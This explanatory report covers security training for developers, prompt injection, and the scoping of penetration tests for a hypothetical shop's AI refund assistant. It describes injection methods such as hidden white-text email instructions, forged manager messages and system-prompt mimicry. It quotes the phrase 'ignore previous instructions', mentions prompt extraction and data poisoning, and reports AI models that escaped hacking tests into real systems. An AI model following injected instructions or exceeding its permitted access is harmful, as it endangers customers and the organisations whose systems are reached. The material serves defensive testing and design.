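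A checklist can prompt a team to think about such rules. In Šmarjov's thesis, the checklist had a slightly stronger association with fewer reported flaws than the training did (p = 0.030). Unlike the training, it was also associated with less severe flaws and lower bounty payments.

Still, the checklist result has many of the same weaknesses as the training result. The correction that raised the p-value for training raises this one to about 0.054, and the age of the projects could again have affected the comparison. Completing a list of 202 items is also a sign of a careful team. Šmarjov sensibly rejected checklists when the person responsible admitted to ticking everything without thinking, but this left the more conscientious teams in the checklist group.

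Developers may also know how to write secure code but lack a reason to do it. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for secure code with 84 students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Each team spent a semester building a multiplayer game for Android phones. Eight teams could earn bonus points towards their course grade by improving their results on automated security scans. The other six could earn the same number of points for general code quality. Both groups saw the security scans, so the difference between them was what they were rewarded for.

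The teams rewarded for security had a median of 5 scanner warnings per 100 lines of code, compared with 8 in the other group (p = 0.034). But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed the phone app and the server separately. The groups also differed by the end of the first stage, before anyone could earn a bonus. The researchers' model estimates that the average server then had about 18 warnings in the security group and 56 in the other. The groups had mostly different instructors, and the security teams were larger, so the groups may have differed from the start. The prospect of a bonus probably doesn't explain the early difference, because the scheme rewarded improvement from the first stage to the next, which gave students no reason to start with clean code.

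Rass and colleagues also report that the security group's servers changed more between stages, which they interpret as greater effort. But under their formula, the average for these servers means that the density of warnings rose almost fivefold, compared with less than threefold in the other group. A few extreme values may have caused this, and the difference was not significant, but either way the result is not evidence that the bonus worked.

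Scanner warnings are also not the same as exploitable flaws. In a small pilot, about three-quarters of the warnings came from a tool that checks general code quality. A company that spends money to reduce warnings may end up with tidier code that has the same serious flaws.

### Whom to train when AI writes the code

Most secure coding courses are designed for people who will write the code themselves, which engineers at companies that build AI do less and less. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Teaching engineers to write safe database queries has little direct effect if they no longer write queries.

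AI models already avoid some of the mistakes that courses teach developers to avoid. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those who used Gemini. SQL injection was possible on 21% of the websites built without AI and about 10% of those built with it. Most other flaws were about as common in both groups, and overall security scores did not clearly differ. A course for people who use AI should therefore spend less time on password storage and more on what the AI still leaves out.

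Some of these omissions occur because nobody asked for security. Kharma and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT often wrote insecure programs even though it could recognise and explain the flaws when asked. Human developers can behave similarly. Ryan and colleagues describe research in which developers who had to store passwords in a database did not use what they knew about security unless someone told them to. In both cases, including the security requirement in the task would help. A product manager can do that, so it may be worth training the people who specify features as well as those who program them.

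Someone must also check the generated code. One participant in the Gemini study trusted it because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe. Others said that their experience helped them find weak points. Training could help reviewers partly by making them less trusting. Šmarjov describes a study at the software company Dropbox, where developers who had taken part in a hacking competition were less confident that their own code was secure than developers without such training. The competitors' code also drew fewer warnings of possible vulnerabilities. However, people who join hacking competitions may already be more careful, and the study looked at code that the developers had written themselves. None of the experiments described here tested whether a course helps people find flaws in code written by AI.

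The engineers who configure the AI assistant may be the best people to train first. They choose the framework, write the standing instructions and prepare the starter project, so one good decision can affect all the code that follows. In a notice beside Madou's article, Secure Code Warrior says that it and RMIT University had 16 AI models generate 1,760 programs and found an average of 15 vulnerabilities in each. The company says the risk can be predicted from the model and the framework. The notice doesn't explain how the testers counted vulnerabilities, and the company sells tools for managing such risks. If the claim is right, a shop could prevent many flaws by choosing a different framework before it trains anyone, but it would still need someone who understands the business well enough to notice that the refund function has no limit.

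## Does training about attacks on AI models help the teams that build with them?

A developer who notices that the refund function has no limit may still not know how an attacker could use the assistant to exploit it. Teaching this requires a newer kind of course that covers attacks on AI models and the software around them. No published experiment appears to have counted the flaws in what developers build after taking such a course. The argument for these courses is based mainly on how the attacks work and on signs that many developers don't know about them.

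### What ordinary courses leave out

*Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most traditional security curricula do not yet cover weaknesses specific to language models, so a developer could finish such a course without hearing of prompt injection.

Data poisoning is another likely gap. If the shop's assistant keeps learning from its conversations, an attacker could send hundreds of messages that teach it to treat a certain phrase as proof that a complaint is justified. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting aggressive messages within 24 hours.

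Attackers can also extract private data from a model. If the shop trains its model on old customer emails, an outsider may be able to recover parts of them from the model's answers or work out whether a particular email was used. Developers who guard the customer database carefully may not realise that the model holds some of the same information.

Ordinary courses teach developers to limit an account's permissions, but the limits matter more for an AI agent, a system that uses a model to take actions through software tools. A conventional refund program with too many permissions is dangerous if it has a bug or someone steals its password, while an agent with the same permissions is dangerous whenever it reads a stranger's email, because it could follow instructions written in the message.

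*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes one specialised course, in which students carry out a prompt injection attack on a review site and make a model reveal its hidden instructions. They also plant a document containing a malicious instruction for an agent to retrieve. Because the agent has a badly designed tool, following the instruction runs the attacker's command on the computer.

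### Why no coding rule removes prompt injection

Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the customer's order number, and sends the number separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats whatever arrives for the placeholder as a value to look up. If an attacker types a command there, the database only searches for an order whose number matches that text.

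A language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from everything that came before.

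Developers can put the email between tags that mark it as data, and the model's maker can train the model to give the shop's instructions priority. Both measures can make an attack harder, but the tags are only more text in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the email. If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, a parameterised query blocks SQL injection however many times the attacker tries.

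Knowing about SQL injection may even lead developers to the wrong defence. David C has met many experienced web security professionals who assume that prompt injection is conceptually similar. He also warns against blocking known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component whose privileges an outsider can misuse by giving it misleading input.

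His view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is a judgement about how current models work, and a different kind of model might prove him wrong. Until then, it is safest to assume that an attacker could use any email to take control of the assistant.

### What a trained team can change

If an attacker controls everything the assistant writes, the damage depends on what the surrounding code allows, and the shop's own developers write that code.

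Teams can start with the tools the model may call. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can't refund other people's orders, so the assistant shouldn't be able to while handling that customer's email.

To apply this rule, the application could identify the customer from a login, since an email's sender address is easy to forge, and pass that identity directly to the refund function. The model would supply only an order number. The function would check that the order belongs to the customer, refund no more than the price paid, and return the money to the original card. An email telling the assistant to refund ten purchases to a new card would fail because the model couldn't specify a new card. A customer could still use hidden text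 to get an undeserved refund on their own order, but that fraud would be much smaller.

The shop could also require an employee to approve refunds above, say, $50. The employee should see the order and the amount from the shop's database, because an attacker who controls the assistant also controls its summary of the case. But someone who handles hundreds of requests a day may still start approving them by habit. If a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, ETSI requires it to build and maintain technical measures that support that oversight.

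Ordinary code can check the assistant's output before it reaches the user, for instance by blocking any reply that contains a card number. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), by the AI company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested several ways to stop a model from leaking secrets. Defences that relied on the model failed, while a fixed rule in the application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

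If those attacks were a random sample of what the shop will face, the leak rate would probably be below 0.02%. But real attackers adapt to defences, so the true rate could be higher. A fixed rule also works only for things that can be clearly defined, such as a password, and not for judgements such as whether a customer deserves a refund.

The shop should keep passwords out of the assistant's instructions, because users may be able to get the model to reveal them. In 2023, outsiders used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its code name, Sydney. The shop should also give the assistant only the current customer's orders and avoid training the model on private emails unless necessary, because the model can't leak data it never receives.

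Developers can take all of these measures without understanding much about how a model works internally, but they need to know that an attacker can use the model against the shop. Software frameworks may eventually do some of this work. David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, which he attributes to better defaults and approaches that followed a decade of breaches. If prompt injection declines in the same way, courses may matter most before safe defaults become common.

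### What do developers know?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China for *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*. When asked about security and privacy, the developers tended to talk about harmful content and false answers, problems that users can see. They showed little awareness of security vulnerabilities and relied almost entirely on improvised safeguards.

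These developers worked alone or in small groups, and only one had a background in security or privacy. The researchers recruited 26 of them through two social media platforms. Engineers at a large company may know more, or at least have a security team to ask.

Zhang and colleagues identified lack of training as one of the main obstacles. But the developers were also short of time and money, put features ahead of security and found platform policies unclear, and a course would not solve those problems.

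Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models. A background in machine learning had no significant relationship with concern. The survey is too small to show that machine-learning engineers need security training most. The two measures of security background had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning had p-values of 0.101 and 0.056, which is not a large difference. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. The researchers also recruited partly at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be out of date.

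Earlier studies found similar gaps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, reports that practitioners lacked the means to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. In 2019 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from other security threats.

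*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites another study in which 83 practitioners had low security awareness overall. But the paper concludes that incidents involving machine learning were less common than other security incidents, so practitioners may have had good reason to worry more about stolen passwords. That reasoning is less convincing for an AI assistant that reads emails from strangers and can transfer money.

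Finished products also give some indication of what developers know. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) used 143,745 queries to test a range of systems, including 37 real-world applications, and found the real-world applications more vulnerable than those used in research. This suggests that many developers aren't using good defences, but it doesn't show whether they are unaware of these defences or have decided they cost too much.

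### What the nearest experiments measured

Nizamani and colleagues added lessons on the risks of language models to a computer science course at Virginia Tech. At the start and end of the semester, they asked 244 students to list security concerns about these models. Prompt injection appeared as a new answer at the end, and more students mentioned data leaks.

The students probably learned something, although the study had no comparison group and some may have heard about prompt injection elsewhere. But the question tested only whether they could name a risk, not whether they could build a safe refund function.

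Kakkad and colleagues tried a more practical approach. They had 15 students play two capture-the-flag games, in which players solve security puzzles to reveal a hidden code. In one game, the students had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would mistake a popular cookie for another product. Afterwards, more students than before disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated.

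The researchers had advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and about 93% of the students had played such games before, so the games might work less well for developers with little interest in security. The study measured attitudes, and none of the students had to protect their own chatbot.

An experiment on a different flaw suggests why awareness may not be enough. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. Some used an AI assistant set up to suggest an insecure method. Warnings and security guidelines made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about the assistant's insecure suggestions still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure.

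*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes a classroom tool that can record this kind of behaviour. Instructors give students a secretly poisoned AI coding assistant, log what the students do with its suggestions, then send each student a report and a survey. The tool and Kharma and colleagues' experiment on ordinary web systems both check for flaws in AI-written code, but neither measures whether developers can safely build a product that contains a model.

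A classroom version of the randomised trial outlined earlier could measure that. Every student would build a small refund assistant, but half would first take a course on attacks against AI models. Assessors would check whether each assistant's refund function could pay a stranger and whether its model could access another customer's orders. Both checks have yes-or-no answers, so the result wouldn't depend on how often a particular attack worked.

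If 60% of the untrained students and 30% of the trained ones left the refund function open to strangers, the study would need about 42 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A course the size of Virginia Tech's could easily supply that many. It could even supply a third group that received a safe starter project but no lessons, to test whether the course adds anything to good defaults. Professional developers might respond differently to the training.

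### What the standards require

Standards already call for this training. ETSI states that an organisation's security training programme "shall include AI security content". The organisation must review this content regularly and adapt it to each person's role. All staff must keep up with AI-related threats, and developers must receive "training in secure coding and system design techniques specific to AI development". Training in system design is important because the measures that would best protect the refund assistant are mostly design decisions.

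NIST's guidance is less specific. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends that training for each role cover "cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats to AI models and their possible mitigations". It gives role-based training high priority, but it presents its recommendations as a starting point that organisations should adapt, and it does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems.

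Neither document cites evidence that the training works. None of the nine references in ETSI's section on training evaluates a course. They include NIST's risk management framework, guides from Google and Cisco, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a collection of guidance on AI security. Booth and colleagues refer only to NIST's risk framework and a list of common vulnerabilities in language-model applications when they recommend training.

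Requiring training without this evidence can still be reasonable, since a short course costs little compared with the harm a badly designed refund tool could do. But a company could satisfy the requirement with a course that has no effect on its products. ETSI also requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and an auditor can check that directly by reviewing what the refund assistant's account is allowed to do.

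## How is an outside penetration test of an AI system scoped?

An auditor can see from the refund account's permissions that they are too broad, but testers must attack the system to learn whether a stranger could exploit them through the assistant. Before an outside firm attempts this, it agrees with the shop on a written scope, which states what the testers may attack, what access they get, how long they have and which results count as a break-in. Testers can find only the flaws that the scope lets them reach, so a short list of findings may reflect a narrow scope rather than a secure product.

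### Who asks for the test?

The shop's engineers may want a test to find flaws before attackers do, so they would have the testers examine the refund function, which is new and moves money. The sales staff may want a clean report to show a large customer, and they could get one without lying by limiting the test to the public website. A customer told only that the testers found no critical flaws can't tell which test the shop bought, so the customer should also ask for the scope.

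Recent rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models mention outside testing and audits, but they do little to settle how the shop's test should be scoped. The EU's AI Act does not require even those developers to have outsiders test their models. Its preamble, as quoted by the news site The Decoder, allows adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing".

The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help these developers comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for large-scale risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer may skip this step if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough,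 or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise regular outside security reviews where their own staff lack the expertise. The evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, which would probably rule out a firm that earns most of its income from that developer.

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of advanced models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has internal controls to keep it compliant. This is not a penetration test, so a developer could in principle pass even if its chatbot obeys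 instructions hidden in emails. The comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of these rules would require the shop to test its refund assistant. Pressure to test is more likely to come from a contract, an insurer or the rules of a particular industry, such as card payments.

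### Which layers, and which attacker?

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* divides a penetration test of an AI agent into four layers. The first is the model's reasoning, where testers try to change the agent's goal through prompt injection and other methods. The second is the tools, where they try to call functions without permission or with altered values. The third is the infrastructure, which includes servers, passwords and logs. The fourth is communication between agents, which a shop with only one agent can leave out.

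Testers can bypass the model and send requests directly to the refund function, as a manipulated model would, to see whether it will refund someone else's order. If it does, the shop has a serious flaw however well the model resists hidden instructions. A test that uses only the chat window could miss this flaw, because the model might refuse every time. Testing only the function doesn't show how easily an attacker can get the model to misuse the permissions it legitimately has.

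If the assistant looks up the returns policy in a folder of documents, the test should cover that folder too. The testers should plant a malicious document through a route a real attacker could use, such as an upload form, instead of pasting the text into the model's input. They should also query the document search directly, using a customer's permissions. If the search returns an internal memo, it has failed, even if the model doesn't quote the memo in its answer.

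The shop can't authorise testers to break into layers it doesn't own, such as the model provider's servers, so its scope will usually exclude those layers. The testers can still attack the assistant through the shop's own emails if the model provider's terms allow it.

The scope should also describe the attacker's access and goals. A stranger has only an email address, whereas a dishonest customer has an account and a real order to complain about. A supplier may be able to edit the product descriptions that the assistant reads. Any of them could try to get money they aren't owed, steal other customers' addresses or take the service offline. Testers told only to "test the chatbot" may spend days getting it to swear instead of trying these attacks.

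If an employee approves large refunds, the test may target that person too. OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusion or a flood of requests can get bad decisions past human reviewers. Leaving employees out of the scope makes the test simpler, but the shop then learns nothing about a safeguard it may depend on.

### Two checklists

Testers can use public checklists to avoid overlooking a kind of attack. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, released version 1.0 of its testing guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide has 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is still an incubator project, so its contents may change considerably.

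Several of the tests suit the refund assistant, including those for indirect prompt injection, limits on an agent's behaviour and tools that exceed their boundaries. Others cover false answers, bias and whether users rely too much on AI. These can be serious problems, but they don't let anyone break into the shop's systems. A firm that reports completing 25 of the 32 tests may therefore have skipped the ones that matter most for the assistant's security.

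MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining a first foothold, stealing passwords or causing damage, along with techniques for achieving each one. Labels show whether a technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI and how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest evidence label, "Feasible", as techniques that have worked in a research setting. The highest label is "Realized". An organisation with little money could start by testing for techniques labelled above "Feasible".

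ATLAS is more useful for planning an attack from start to finish, while the OWASP material is more useful for carrying out and judging individual tests. For the refund order hidden in an email, ATLAS has a technique called AI Agent Tool Invocation, which helps the testers see that the injected text is only a step towards calling the refund function. OWASP AI Exchange explains how to send the text by the same route as a real email, repeat the attempt and check what happened afterwards.

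Both checklists have gaps. OWASP AI Exchange leaves ordinary penetration testing to other guides, so a firm that relied on it alone could miss the SQL injection flaw in the order lookup. ATLAS links many of its tactics to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, which the testers would need to consult separately. No public list includes the shop's rule that customers may receive refunds only on their own orders, so the testers have to learn such rules from the shop.

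The lists also go out of date. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, has since counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies, although the 170 may include sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases. A scope that promises "coverage of ATLAS" is therefore vague unless it names the version and the techniques.

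### What do the testers get?

Testers of a shop's AI system may get only the public interface, or a customer account, or the source code and the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the model). Testing through the public interface resembles a stranger's attack, but the testers have days while a stranger may have months. If they find nothing, they may have run out of time before discovering how refunds work. With the source code, they could notice within an hour that the refund function has no limit.

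Giving testers full access to a product, including its code, can make it look worse than it is, because they may report attacks that depend on details few outsiders could learn. The company commissioning the test can ask them to record what an attacker would need to know for each finding. Withholding the code to get a shorter report would leave the same flaws in the product.

Under the EU Code, outside evaluators can get access to the system prompt, the model's raw outputs and a version with the fewest safeguards, depending on the risk. The Code also prohibits developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise, a company could block the particular phrases the evaluators used without fixing the underlying weakness.

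The shop must then decide whether to leave its defences on during the test. Suppose the model obeys 20% of the hidden instructions it receives, and a filter removes 95% of the emails containing them, so about 1% of attacks succeed. A test with the filter on would measure this 1% but not show how much it depends on the filter. An attacker who found a wording the filter never recognises would succeed 20% of the time. Testing with the filter off would reveal this weakness in the model but exaggerate the danger from attacks the filter usually blocks.

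The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing through the system's own interface, with the same filters, model version, prompts, tools and permissions that customers get. It also recommends varying the attacks with synonyms, encodings and different formats to test how easily an attacker can evade the filter. The shop should add a smaller test with the filter off, and the testers should report the attack success rate for each test separately.

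The time limit affects which attacks testers can try. A model may refuse a request in its first reply but comply by the tenth, after the attacker has rephrased it in small steps. A test limited to one message per attack would miss this. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations of advanced models, though a refund assistant is a much smaller target.

A penetration test needs separate budgets for testers' skilled work and for automated attempts. Once a tester has written a malicious email, a program can send it hundreds of times for little money. But sending the same email 10,000 times doesn't replace a day spent studying the assistant's replies and writing a better one.

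### How many tries are enough?

A tester who sends a malicious email once and sees it fail has learned very little, because the model's output is partly random. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail when each has a success rate of p. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten tries and about a 63% chance in 100. Testers should therefore report the attack success rate for each finding, not just "passed" or "failed".

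The same formula shows how much the shop can conclude when the testers never succeed. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If 300 attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

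| Tries in the test, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

An attack that fails 300 times in testing could therefore still probably work within a day of persistent emailing. To show that the attacker's chance of success over 100 tries is below 5%, the testers need nearly 6,000 tries without a success, about 60 times as many as they expect the attacker to make. The shop can also limit how many tries an attacker gets, for example by blocking a sender after three suspicious emails, although the attacker could switch addresses.

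These limits apply only to the attacks tried. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 different emails, each sent ten times. The 1% limit then applies to the average success rate across all 30 emails. For any single email, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. Neither limit covers emails the testers didn't think to write, and a determined attacker may find one that works after reading the assistant's replies.

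The tries must also be independent. Many models have a setting that reduces the randomness of their output, and some systems reuse stored answers. If the assistant gives the same reply every time, sending 300 identical emails provides hardly more evidence than sending one. The testers should use the same settings customers get, clear any stored conversation after each try, and change the emails' wording if the replies never vary.

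Both sides have to agree on what counts as success before they count anything. A model may write "I have refunded your orders" without calling the refund function, or it may call the function without mentioning it. Searching the replies for the word "refunded" would misclassify both cases. OWASP AI Exchange notes that checks further downstream usually work better than scanning the model's output, which for this assistant means checking the payment records.

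An attack's severity has to count as well as how often it succeeds. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries and empties the refund account is worse than one that makes the assistant rude half the time. The shop should decide before the test which outcomes it would never accept, because it will be tempted to dismiss a rare success once it knows how much the fix will cost.

### Reports that go out of date

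A useful report includes steps for repeating each attack, the number of tries and successes, and the exact configuration of the system. It also lists what the testers did not examine. OWASP AI Exchange treats these gaps as findings, which prevents a reader from mistaking an untested function, such as refunds, for a safe one.

The scope should include a retest and specify the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 300 tries before a repair and in none of 300 afterward. If the repair did nothing, all three successes would still fall in the first batch about one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence that the repair worked. The testers need either more tries or a repair they can check without relying on chance. For example, if the shop changes the refund function to accept only the original card, the testers can send it a different card number and check that it refuses.

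That kind of repair also depends less on chance when the model changes. An attack success rate applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, filters and tools. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the new model may respond differently to the same email, and the shop can't conclude anything certain about it from the 300 failures. A model that is better at following instructions could be more useful to customers but also more likely to follow an attacker's. Replacing the model doesn't change the refund function's code, so direct tests of the function's limits remain valid until someone edits the function or the account it uses.

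The shop can reduce this problem by using a fixed model version, if its supplier offers one, and rerunning the saved attacks before switching to another. It should also rerun them after changing the system prompt or adding a tool. These reruns take little effort, but they cover only old attacks. A major change, such as letting the assistant issue gift cards, requires new testing by people who understand what the change makes possible.

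### When the test reaches the outside world

Testing an AI system that can act may harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The models had limited network access for installing software. They used a previously unknown flaw in the software that provided this access to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*).

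Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, so they treated real computers as part of the exercise.

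SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* describes three cases in which AI models affected systems outside a test. In one, a fictional company in the exercise had the same internet domain as a real company, and the model reached the real company's database. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and several outside computers downloaded it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, but stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the test.

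Such events were rare. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and warns that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry-wide pattern. But even a low rate produces incidents when a company runs that many tests. Developers also could not rely on victims to alert them, since two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* adds that the company had removed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Removing safeguards can make a test more informative, but it can also make an escape more dangerous.

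These were evaluations of models' hacking skills, not penetration tests of products. The refund assistant is unlikely to scan thousands of computers, but it can email real customers and move real money. The testing firm may also attack it with its own AI agents.

The rules of engagement are the part of the scope that limits the testers, and they normally list the permitted targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that these rules rest on the assumption that the test environment works as both sides believe. Before the test begins, someone should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Network controls should enforce the isolation, because telling the model it is offline does not disconnect it.

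Someone should also be able to cut the connection by hand, a safeguard that CSET analyst Jessica Ji recommended for risky tests in comments to CNN. Invented companies should have web addresses reserved for examples, so that they can't match a real site. Because Anthropic found its earliest incident months after it occurred, SC Media suggests that buyers ask whether the testing firm could later identify which of their runs a configuration error had affected. To do this, the firm must record the versions and settings for every run, and the contract should require it to tell the shop about such errors.

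### A scope for the refund assistant

Put together, these decisions might give the shop the following scope. The figures are invented, and a larger company would probably want more.

| Decision | What the shop and the testers agree | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to steal money or customer data before the assistant's next release | Rude or false answers that cause no security breach |
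| Layers | Incoming email, model, order lookup, refund function, server and administrator's page | The model supplier's own servers and training data |
| Attackers | A stranger with an email address, and a customer with one real order | A dishonest employee |
| Access | Two customer accounts, source code and system prompt | How long an outsider would take to learn the same details |
| Defences | On for the main test, off for a smaller one | Filters that the shop adds later |
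| Effort | Ten working days, plus 7,000 automated emails | Attacks that take months to prepare |
| Success | Money reaches the wrong card, a refund exceeds the price paid, or one customer's data reaches another | Harm that neither side foresaw |
| Containment | A separate copy with invented customers, a simulated payment service and no route to the internet | Faults that exist only in the live installation |
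| Report and retest | Rates, configurations and untested areas within a week, and a retest after repairs | Changes made after the retest |

The separate copy of the assistant used for testing must match the live one as closely as possible. If it uses an older model or a refund account with fewer permissions, the testers will be testing a different product. They can check for such differences by comparing the copy's settings with the live server's, without attacking customers' accounts.

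Before any attack, the testers send ordinary complaints to confirm that the assistant issues legitimate refunds. If the assistant had stopped working, every attempt to steal money would fail, but those failures wouldn't show that it was secure.

The main email test starts with a plausible complaint from one of the invented customers about a broken kettle. Below it, in hidden white text, the testers add an instruction to refund ten other people's orders to a made-up card number. They send the email through the copy's normal mail system because the software that prepares emails for the model may delete the hidden text, so the model never sees the instruction, or may convert it to plain text that looks like the rest of the email.

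The testers write 20 versions of the hidden instruction. Some claim to come from the shop's manager, some imitate the format of the system prompt, and others spread the request over several emails. A program sends each version 300 times with the filters on and 50 times with them off, for a total of 7,000 tries, and starts a fresh conversation each time. If a version never succeeds with the filters on, its success rate is probably below about 1%. For the 50 tries with the filters off, the limit is about 6%.

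After each try, the program checks the simulated payment service and the log of calls to the refund function. If the service recorded a payment to the invented card, the attack fully succeeded. If the model requested the payment but the function blocked it, the testers record that the model failed and the application code stopped the attack. If one version produces 12 such requests in 300 tries and no payments, the shop knows that the model obeys this instruction about 4% of the time and that the function's limits blocked all 12 requests.

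The testers should next attack those limits directly. They send the function another customer's order number, a new card, a negative amount and the same refund request twice within a second. They also test the order lookup for SQL injection and try the factory password on the administrator's page. None of these attacks needs to be repeated hundreds of times, but the double refund should be tried several times because it may depend on timing.

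The testers spend the remaining days combining the weaknesses they have found. For example, if the assistant reveals order numbers to strangers and the refund function checks only that an order number exists, they try to use both flaws to steal refunds. The scope should allow this, because a list of separate tests fixed in advance would miss combinations that become visible only after the first attacks succeed.

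## What do outside tests find in AI products, and what do they miss?

Three firms that sell penetration tests report that AI products do badly in them. The tests find both old kinds of flaws, such as SQL injection, and new ones, such as prompt injection. The number of flaws that testers miss is much harder to estimate, but comparisons between testers suggest that one person working alone can miss most of them.

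### Three firms' figures

Cobalt sells penetration tests through an online platform and gives its data to an outside research firm, the Cyentia Institute, for analysis. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) calls the equivalent category "serious" and defines it as findings rated high or critical.

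A report by CyberCX (2026), an Australian and New Zealand security company owned by Accenture, draws on more than 7,500 pieces of testing work for over 1,400 customers. Half of the company's penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe flaw, which CyberCX describes as almost double the rate for web applications. Shadow AI Watch, a site that summarised the full report, gives that rate as 26%.

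BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report 2026* (2026) is based on 4,970 tests over 12 months. Its testers rated 12.7% of AI findings critical or high, a larger share than for anything else the company tests. This was BreachLock's first year of formal AI testing, and its founder, Seemant Sehgal, calls the sample "early".

| Firm | What it counts | AI products | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
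| Cobalt | Share of findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| CyberCX | Share of tests with at least one severe finding | 50% | 26% for web applications |
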